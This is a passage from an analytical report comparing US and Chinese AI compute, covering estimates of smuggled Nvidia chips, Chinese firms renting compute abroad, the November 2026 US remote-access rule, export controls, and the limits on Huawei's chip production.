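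Using one detection rate for every case is also a problem. A scheme worth billions of dollars involves more people and paperwork than one worth $50 million, so it seems more likely to be discovered. Dividing the whole database by 25 percent implies that there are about three undiscovered schemes the size of Supermicro's for each known one. Investigators might instead find half of the compute in very large schemes and a tenth of the rest. The total would then be about 370,000 H100e, well below the median, if the 130,000 H100e that arrived are split between large and small cases in the same proportion as the allegations. The true rates could just as easily raise the total, for example if the largest schemes are better protected.

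Public records alone would reveal almost none of this trade. C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million, or about 430 chips at roughly $31,000 each. It found 56 more in six months of Chinese government procurement records. C4ADS acknowledges that these counts almost certainly understate the true volume. They are about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. The larger estimates depend on a few big investigations and on assumptions about what those investigations missed.

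### Sellers inside China

The second side of the model does not need a detection rate for smuggling. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so sellers can advertise, and reporters can find them and ask about their business. The calculation is:

smuggled chips = (number of sellers × chips per seller per year) ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through such sellers

In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips, and spoke to 11. From these reports, Epoch AI estimates that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024. It widens the range to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a number.

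The number of chips each seller moves is far less certain. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. It allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in that period, and one seller reportedly handled nearly $400 million of them.

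The midpoints of the two ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips sold per seller in 2024, which gives 117,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through these sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to around 143,000. Before this adjustment, the total would be under 8,000 chips if both figures were at the bottom of their ranges and 1.8 million if both were at the top.

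This side of the model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is higher than the diversion estimate's because this side multiplies the number of sellers by their sales, so high values for both compound.

### The combined estimate

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by drawing a random value from each and averaging them, with more weight on the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Repeating this gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total compute and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

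The combined median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight. This happens because both distributions have a long tail of high values. For example, if each estimate could be 300,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million with equal probability, each would have a median of 500,000. But if the two vary independently, more than half of the possible pairs include at least one 1.5 million, and the median of the pairs' averages is 900,000. Part of the increase in Epoch AI's central figure therefore comes from how it combined the estimates. The midpoint of the two medians is 615,000.

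Averaging also narrows the range. The top is about nine times the bottom for the diversion estimate and ten times for the seller estimate, but less than six times for the combined estimate. That extra precision is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are mostly independent, but five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may be the same ones in the Supermicro indictment. The lower end deserves the most caution, because Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, while its diversion estimate alone extends down to 180,000.

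For the national gap, the uncertainty about smuggling matters a great deal. If the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 72 percent of it was in the United States, the American total was 14.4 million. Adding smuggled chips to China's other 1.1 million gives these ratios:

- with 290,000 smuggled H100e, about 10 to 1
- with 660,000, about 8 to 1
- with 1.6 million, about 5 to 1

The United States is far ahead even on the highest figure. When Epoch AI released its data on chip owners, it noted that closing most of the gap would take millions of smuggled chips.

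### How independent the other estimates are

Two earlier estimates are lower. The first came from Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). They estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria then extended the estimate through 2025. Epoch AI reran both models to compare them with its own, which gives slightly different figures from the published ones:

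| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Chips, both years | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

(The figures are medians, so the two years do not add up exactly to the totals.)

The three estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 as its starting point. Epoch AI's seller calculation uses CNAS's method, its range for the number of sellers in 2024 and most of its range for sales per seller. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical seller sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The main independent evidence is Epoch AI's database of diversions, but turning that into a total requires the detection rate, which is uncertain. The agreement is therefore some evidence for the estimates,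 but much weaker evidence than if the three were independent.

Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about which chips people smuggled. Epoch AI's chip count for the two years is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its H100e total is 47 percent higher. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes about 83 percent of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 percent in the CNAS estimate, with older, slower A100s making up the rest. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were the faster B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. Epoch AI's mix seems better supported for 2025, because the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available chip on the Chinese market, and the Supermicro indictment also mentions B200s.

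Estimates also lose their units as people repeat them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This could be Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips, equivalent to 663,000 H100e, or ChinaTalk's estimate of 378,000 chips, equivalent to 452,000 H100e. It is probably one of the existing estimates and not a fourth.

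None of these estimates covers 2026. Smuggling, measured in H100e, appears to have roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because of the ban on H20 sales, so extending the trend would be risky. The United States has since allowed sales of the more powerful H200, which could reduce demand for smuggled chips if the legal ones arrive. Prosecutors have also disrupted several large operations. BISI describes a second federal case from March 2026, involving $170 million.

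### The mismatch in Malaysia's trade records

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on indictments or interviews with sellers. When one country exports goods to another, both usually record the trade, and the two records should roughly match. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

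In Epoch AI's list of cases, the Megaspeed chips cost about $15,000 per H100e, and several cases involving older H100s work out to $25,000. If the whole $3.2 billion difference consisted of AI servers at these prices, it would represent 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, or about 20 to 30 percent of the central smuggling estimate. The number would be lower if the Chinese records used gray-market prices, which can be one and a half to two times as high.

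Legal trade may explain some of the mismatch. Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could count as Malaysian in China's records and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. TrendForce (2025) reported that Supermicro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled racks there since 2023. Some servers also contain no restricted chips. Still, $3.2 billion is a large amount to explain in these ways.

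Seizures are tiny by comparison. On October 15, 2026, Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 servers with AI chips worth $12.2 million, after seizing another 72 servers in June (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). It would take about 260 shipments the size of October's to equal the mismatch. Officials said only that the October shipment was bound for another Asian country. Epoch AI's database leaves out smuggling attempts known to have failed, since those chips add nothing to China's compute.

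The mismatch should not be added to the 660,000 H100e, because it may include some of the same chips. Megaspeed's data centers are in Malaysia, and BISI lists Malaysia among the countries involved in the Supermicro case. But the mismatch does help a little to narrow the detection rate. If investigators had found 80 percent of all smuggling, the total would be only about 165,000 H100e, and the Malaysian gap could account for nearly all of it, leaving little for any other country. That makes the highest detection rates look doubtful. The trade data are much weaker evidence against a rate of 10 percent, because a total of 1.3 million H100e would be possible if most of the chips came through other countries or were missing from the Chinese records as well.

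## Compute that Chinese developers can use, including rentals abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted Nvidia chips by renting them in another country and sending its work over the internet. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, did this with more than 2,000 B200 chips at a data center in Norway. The British cloud company Nscale supplied them. Counts by location and by owner both leave these chips out of China's total.

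Most such rentals were legal until November 2026. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经), explains that American export rules mainly controlled the movement of physical goods. If a data center in Southeast Asia bought its chips legally and kept them, a Chinese customer who only submitted jobs online usually broke no rule. The exceptions were customers on an American blacklist, customers who hid their ownership behind a shell company, and anyone who moved the chips to China. People in the industry told the magazine that many Chinese AI companies now train their models abroad and run inference at home. Rentals may therefore matter more for training than their share of China's total compute suggests.

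### Why nobody publishes the figure

Nscale's deal with ByteDance became public only because Nscale applied to list its shares in the United States. Its filing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring, which provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, only as a significant customer. The Financial Times later found that Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, one of which gives Tencent access to 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia (AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026)).

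Cloud companies know who their direct customers are but have little reason to tell anyone. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knew of no provider that had told the public or the American government how much compute it rents to Chinese customers. Disclosure is also limited on the Chinese side. The largest tenant of China's data centers does not file an annual report with American regulators (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*).

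The American government may not know the figure either. In August 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, was still mapping how Chinese companies rented chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). When BIS restricted the practice in November, it gave no estimate of the compute involved (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

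King estimated upper and lower bounds on the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. From the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 through 2025, she subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million. She then subtracted the compute that American frontier developers use, which left 11 million, and lowered the estimate to about 9 million after looking more closely at Nvidia's smaller customers. This upper bound is very loose, since Chinese companies would have to be renting every chip on the market to reach it. Her lower bound, based on reported deals, is 670,000 H100e, and she thought the true figure was probably close to that if the reports were accurate.

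### From location to user

In December 2026, Konstantin Pilz, the lead author of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and his coauthor Khan published projections for the end of the year that include foreign rentals. They put American compute at 11 times China's by location and 8.1 times China's by user. Chinese companies rent about 670,000 B300e abroad in their estimate, or a third of all the compute they can use. (King's lower bound is also 670,000, but in H100e, so it is only 40 percent as large.)

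To get from one ratio to the other, take each country's installed compute, subtract what foreigners use there, and add what its own companies use abroad:

compute by user = installed compute − compute used by foreigners + compute used abroad

If 670,000 B300e is a third of what Chinese companies can use, their total is about 2 million, of which 1.3 million is in China. Multiplying by the two ratios gives the American totals:

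| Count | United States (B300e) | China (B300e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 14.7 million | 1.3 million | 11 to 1 |
| By user | 16.3 million | 2.0 million | 8.1 to 1 |

If only China's total changed, the ratio would fall to 7.3 to 1. It falls to 8.1 to 1 instead because American companies also use chips abroad. Their implied gain of 1.6 million B300e is more than twice China's, but it raises the American total by about 11 percent, while rentals raise China's by half. These totals are approximate because "a third" is a rounded figure.

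The ratio of 11 to 1 by location is higher than the 7 to 1 implied by Epoch AI's customs-based shares. The two estimates seem to differ mostly on China. If the world had 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and grew to 2.6 times that number in 2026, the total would be 52 million. The table's American total would be about 71 percent of that, compared with Epoch AI's 72 percent, while its Chinese total would be 6 percent, compared with Epoch AI's 10 percent. One possible reason is that the estimates include different numbers of smuggled chips.

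Counting compute by user also misses some of the compute that runs Chinese models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so data centers full of American chips also serve Chinese models (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). If an American cloud company runs a Chinese model for a customer in Brazil, the compute probably counts as American, although the Chinese developer gains a user. This has little effect on who can train the best model, but it lets Chinese models reach more people than China's own compute could serve.

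### The top five developers

Pilz and Khan also estimated how much compute individual developers can use, which earlier data sets had barely covered for China. They project that at the end of 2026, the top five American developers will have an average of 1.37 million B300e and the top five Chinese developers an average of 130,000. The ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18.

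In H100e, the older unit, 130,000 B300e is about 325,000, or four times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The American average is about 3.4 million H100e, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. A leading developer in either country therefore probably relies on several sites.

The gap between top developers is wider than the national gap by user because American compute is more concentrated. The five American developers together have 6.85 million B300e, or about 42 percent of the American total by user. The five Chinese developers have 650,000, or about 32 percent of China's total. Some of the remaining Chinese compute runs video and product recommendations, and some belongs to smaller AI developers. China could narrow the gap between top developers without new chips by giving its leading companies a larger share of the ones it has.

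The ratio between the top five developers falls to 6.2 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth. B300e, like H100e, measures only arithmetic, and the chips Chinese companies use tend to have more bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic.

Suppose an American developer has 100 B300s and a Chinese one has 25 H200s, which count as 10 B300e. By arithmetic, the ratio is 10 to 1. But each B300 moves 8 terabytes per second between memory and logic, and each H200 moves 4.8:

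American bandwidth = 100 × 8 = 800 terabytes per second

Chinese bandwidth = 25 × 4.8 = 120 terabytes per second

The ratio by bandwidth is 6.7 to 1. The weaker H20 has an even larger effect. About 167 H20s make up 10 B300e. At 4 terabytes per second each, they would have 667 terabytes per second of bandwidth, nearly as much as the American developer has. A few H20s in a Chinese developer's fleet can therefore change the ratio a lot.

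The 6.2 to 1 ratio is therefore better for comparing how many users the leading developers could serve, and the 10 to 1 ratio is better for comparing their capacity for training.

### Comparing the estimates of foreign rentals

An October 2026 estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP) is lower. The South China Morning Post reported it, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarized that report in Russian. IFP estimated that Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100e abroad in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Dividing by 2.5 puts all the estimates in the same unit:

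| Estimate of compute rented abroad | H100e | B300e |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound, May 2026 | 670,000 | 270,000 |
| ChinaTalk, central estimate, early 2026 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| IFP, 2026 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Pilz and Khan, end of 2026 | 1,700,000 | 670,000 |
| IFP, end of 2027 | 2,800,000 | 1,120,000 |
| King, upper bound, May 2026 | 9,000,000 | 3,600,000 |

For 2026, Pilz and Khan's estimate of rented compute is about two-thirds higher than IFP's October estimate. The two totals for all the compute that Chinese companies can use are much closer, at about 5 million H100e from Pilz and Khan and 4.6 million from IFP. Without rentals, Pilz and Khan estimate 3.3 million in China and IFP estimates 3.6 million, so most of the disagreement is about rentals. Pilz and Khan's estimates also come from IFP, so the similar totals are weak confirmation.

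The known deals are not enough to determine which figure is better. ByteDance's chips in Norway and Tencent's in Indonesia come to roughly 8,000 B300e, a little over 1 percent of Pilz and Khan's figure. The rest of that figure depends on deals with less public detail and on assumptions about what remains hidden.

The amount of compute inside China is uncertain too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that would be about 1.8 million H100e, though older chips would provide less. IFP's October estimate puts smuggled chips at 22 percent of China's total, or about 1 million H100e.

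### Estimating compute from what users consume

Another way to check the total is to estimate how much compute China's AI services would need. A separate ChinaTalk analysis did this and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, almost exactly the same figure. Its author did not see the newsletter's count of chips until both estimates were finished.

He began with inference, estimating that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendations, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers who connect their own software to a model were the largest category, at about 50,000 H100e, assuming that Chinese demand was 40 percent of American demand. About 300 million casual chatbot users sending a few short questions a day would need only around 1,000 H100e.

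Chips that serve users are not busy all the time, since demand falls at night and companies keep spare capacity for peaks. ChinaTalk assumed that they are in use 55 percent of the time:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

For training, the starting point was the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. ChinaTalk raised this by half for likely underreporting, then estimated how many runs of various sizes all Chinese developers carry out in a year. The total was 298 million H100e-hours. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours:

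298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

Adding the two gives about 558,000 H100e, which ChinaTalk treats as the minimum China could have. The last step allows for chips that are in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or idle between training runs. ChinaTalk assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

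The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. Little evidence supports any particular value in that range, and this one assumption makes the estimate five times the minimum.

The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for their next run. If 20 percent is the share of all chips working at a given moment, it should apply only to the working chips. Spread over a full year, 298 million hours of training would keep about 34,000 H100e busy. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000, and dividing by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's result. The close match with the chip count is therefore weak evidence that 2.8 million is right. The demand estimate makes it hard to believe that China has only a few hundred thousand H100e, but it is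 far too imprecise to show how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk also projected demand to the end of 2026. If inference doubled during the year, China would need about 5 million H100e, close to what Pilz and Khan expect it to have. If inference grew fivefold, the rate at which global AI use had been growing, China would need 11 million. But if most chips really are idle at any moment, companies could meet much of the new demand by using the idle ones.

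### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 19, 2026, the United States began restricting foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on American technology.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in one of these countries, so the rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, like ByteDance's. The rule also applies when a data center switches chips it already has to serving such customers.

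Compute is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit applies to all of a data center's Chinese customers combined, and it counts sites that share work over a network as one data center. Little of the current trade could continue under the limit, because supplying 670,000 B300e in portions of 760 H100s would take about 2,200 separate data centers.

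Data centers that already provide more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." An exception for some commercial recommendation systems could let companies such as ByteDance keep some foreign compute for shopping and social media. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except in qualifying sales to companies headquartered in the United States.

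Reuters reported on November 12, citing three unnamed people, that some Chinese companies had contacted data center operators about reserving foreign capacity before the rules tightened (Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). Nvidia had also imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

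*中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, describes some early effects. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, a United Arab Emirates company that reportedly supplied Nvidia computing to Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. These are signs that new capacity will be harder to get, but they do not show that Chinese customers have lost the chips they already rent. The deadline for those customers' suppliers has not yet passed.

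If all foreign rentals ended, Chinese companies would lose about a third of their compute. By Pilz and Khan's numbers, the ratio of American to Chinese compute, counted by user, would rise from 8.1 to about 12, or to nearly 13 if American companies took over the same chips. The actual effect will depend on how many licenses BIS grants and how well it can identify customers behind intermediaries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes both firm enforcement and a bargain with China as possible but predicts something in between. A bill to give remote access the same legal status as chip exports passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 but has not become law.

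Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, could be more exposed than the national average. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that it had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Bloomberg also reported that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though the company disputes the documents behind the report (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

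The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign compute entirely. If the pace of releases were proportional to compute, a doubling of that time would mean that about half of the compute Moonshot uses to develop models is abroad. That is plausible for a company that trains overseas and serves users at home, but the pace probably isn't proportional to compute, because Moonshot could move chips from inference to training, train smaller models or find more efficient methods.

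Z.AI has also reportedly had trouble developing GLM-5.5, a model it had planned to release in November. The new rule is unlikely to be the main cause, since most of the training for a November release should have happened before the rule took effect.

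## Why the gap exists and whether it will widen

Chinese companies rent chips abroad largely because they have too few at home. American export controls limit what they can buy, and Chinese factories cannot make enough good chips to replace the missing imports. Since January 2026 the Chinese government has worsened the shortage by blocking most purchases of the H200, the best AI chip the United States lets China buy.

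### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as the Nvidia A100, which dates from 2020. The ban was meant to make it harder for China to gather enough chips to develop or run AI models at scale, as McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

The first rule applied only to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling the H800, which exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange condition, and Nvidia replaced the H800 with the much weaker H20. The government added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20, which froze Chinese orders. Jensen Huang, then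 Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump, and in July Nvidia announced that it would get its licenses, according to Epoch AI.

By then the Chinese government had its own objections to H20 sales and quietly blocked them. The same happened with the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 exports, and a January 2026 rule let companies apply case by case. Within days, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips could not enter the country. Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's inventory of 700,000, at about $27,000 each, according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say* (2026).

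The United States approved far more AI chips for sale to China than companies delivered. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that "very few" had shipped. The first known deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

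About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping H200-class chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25.

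The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 90,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Sales in earlier quarters can't explain much of the difference if very few chips had shipped by July. Nvidia may not have booked most of the stock as sold, or the unnamed sources may have overstated the number. If the chips exist and Beijing lets them all in, they would add 240,000 B300e to the 1.3 million that Pilz and Khan expect inside China at the end of 2026. The ratio by location would fall from 11:1 to about 9.5:1.

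H200 sales to China are at a standstill as of early December 2026, although American rules still allow them case by case. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have agreed to add a ban on newer chips to the annual defense bill. It would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

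### What limits Chinese production

If China could make enough of its own chips, none of this would matter much. A September 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, gives the most detailed account of why China cannot.

The gap starts with the logic die. Manufacturers print its circuits with lithography machines, and the most advanced machines come almost exclusively from the Dutch company ASML, which cannot sell them to China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slow and expensive, and each pass can introduce defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million with the process for Nvidia's new Rubin generation. Epoch AI expects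 TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030.

Defects also restrict how large a die Huawei can afford to make. A die twice as large is more likely to contain a defect somewhere, and the share of working dies (the yield) falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a 70 percent yield. At the same density of defects, an 800-square-millimeter die would have a yield of:

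0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

This is probably why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is weaker than the 910C it follows. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them for a shell company before the scheme was discovered. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and Huawei shrank its two dies to about 400 square millimeters each. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

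In 2026, memory limits Chinese AI chip production even more than logic dies do. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of that stockpile this year. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, had only begun to make HBM in quantity. Huawei therefore split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR uses slower memory that is easier to get and suits the prefill stage of inference, while the 950DT uses HBM. The estimated mix for 2026 is below.

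| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 870,000 |

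The total is close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100 equivalents. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and more than 40 percent of the computing power comes from chips with foreign memory.

Chip design adds to the disadvantage. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips average 3.9 H100e each, because it can print denser dies, make them larger and give them more power. The whole gap in output is then:

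Number of chips: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 3.9

Computing power per chip: 3.9 H100e ÷ 0.59 H100e ≈ 6.6

Total: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Epoch AI, using rounder inputs, puts this ratio at 25 to 1. The least certain input is the number of Huawei chips. It matches a Wall Street Journal report of the company's plans, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Huawei forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue. That would be only $8,000 per chip, while the older and weaker 910B sold for about $16,000. Huawei may keep many chips for its own data centers, such as Horinger, and record no sale for them. It may also have raised its production plans since the revenue forecast appeared in the spring. But if Huawei made only 750,000 chips in the same mix, the ratio would be more than 50 to 1.

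### Why the stock of chips is less unequal

China's years of buying Nvidia chips are the main reason the United States does not have 25 times as much installed compute as China. In 2024, about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally bought more than 460,000 H100e in all from foreign suppliers. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips gives about 1.1 million, or nearly two-thirds of the 1.76 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025.

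Some of Nvidia's output also goes to other countries. If the United States gets 72 percent of it in 2026, as it has of all compute sold since 2022, that is 16.6 million H100e. Adding a year of each company's production to the earlier totals gives:

United States: 14.4 million + 16.6 million = 31 million H100e

China: 1.76 million + 0.88 million ≈ 2.6 million H100e

The ratio of new chips is 19 to 1, but the ratio of the totals rises only from 8 to 1 to about 12 to 1. This calculation is crude because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design, as well as China's imports, smuggling and smaller chip designers. Still, the result is close to Pilz and Khan's figure of 11 to 1 by location. Because the totals change slowly, the installed gap would keep widening for a while even if Huawei stopped falling further behind in yearly output.

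### Investment, software and electricity

American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and Goldman Sachs projected that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. McGuire argues that China's lack of compute is more a cause of this spending gap than a result of it, since Chinese companies have few chips to fill new data centers with.

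Chinese companies do not appear to be short of money for chips. In January, they were apparently ready to spend $54 billion on two million H200s at $27,000 each. In the fall, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no license, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. On China's unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

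A dollar also buys less computing power in China. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. The B300 has five times the 8-bit speed, so it offers 2.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar. If American companies spent seven times as much as Chinese companies, and bought only B300s while Chinese companies bought only 950DTs, they would get 17.5 times as much arithmetic. They would get only seven times as much memory bandwidth, because the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

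Software makes the gap in usable computing power wider than the gap in rated chip speed. Nvidia released CUDA, the programming system that most AI developers rely on, more than a decade before Huawei introduced its counterpart, CANN. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C delivers about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, although its rated speed is 76 percent of the H100's. DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia chips.

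China can probably reduce this part of the deficit fastest, because software can improve without new factories. The potential gains are large even on good hardware. One Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Meituan's report of a large training run on Chinese chips suggests that CANN has improved since DeepSeek's failure.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. McGuire lists power generation as an area where China equals or surpasses the United States, and cheap, plentiful power lets Chinese companies tolerate inefficient chips. At Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, the servers for all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, well under 1 percent of China's electricity use. But spare power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Extra power would narrow the gap mostly if American companies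 received chips faster than they could connect them to power.

### Forecasts and how they have done so far

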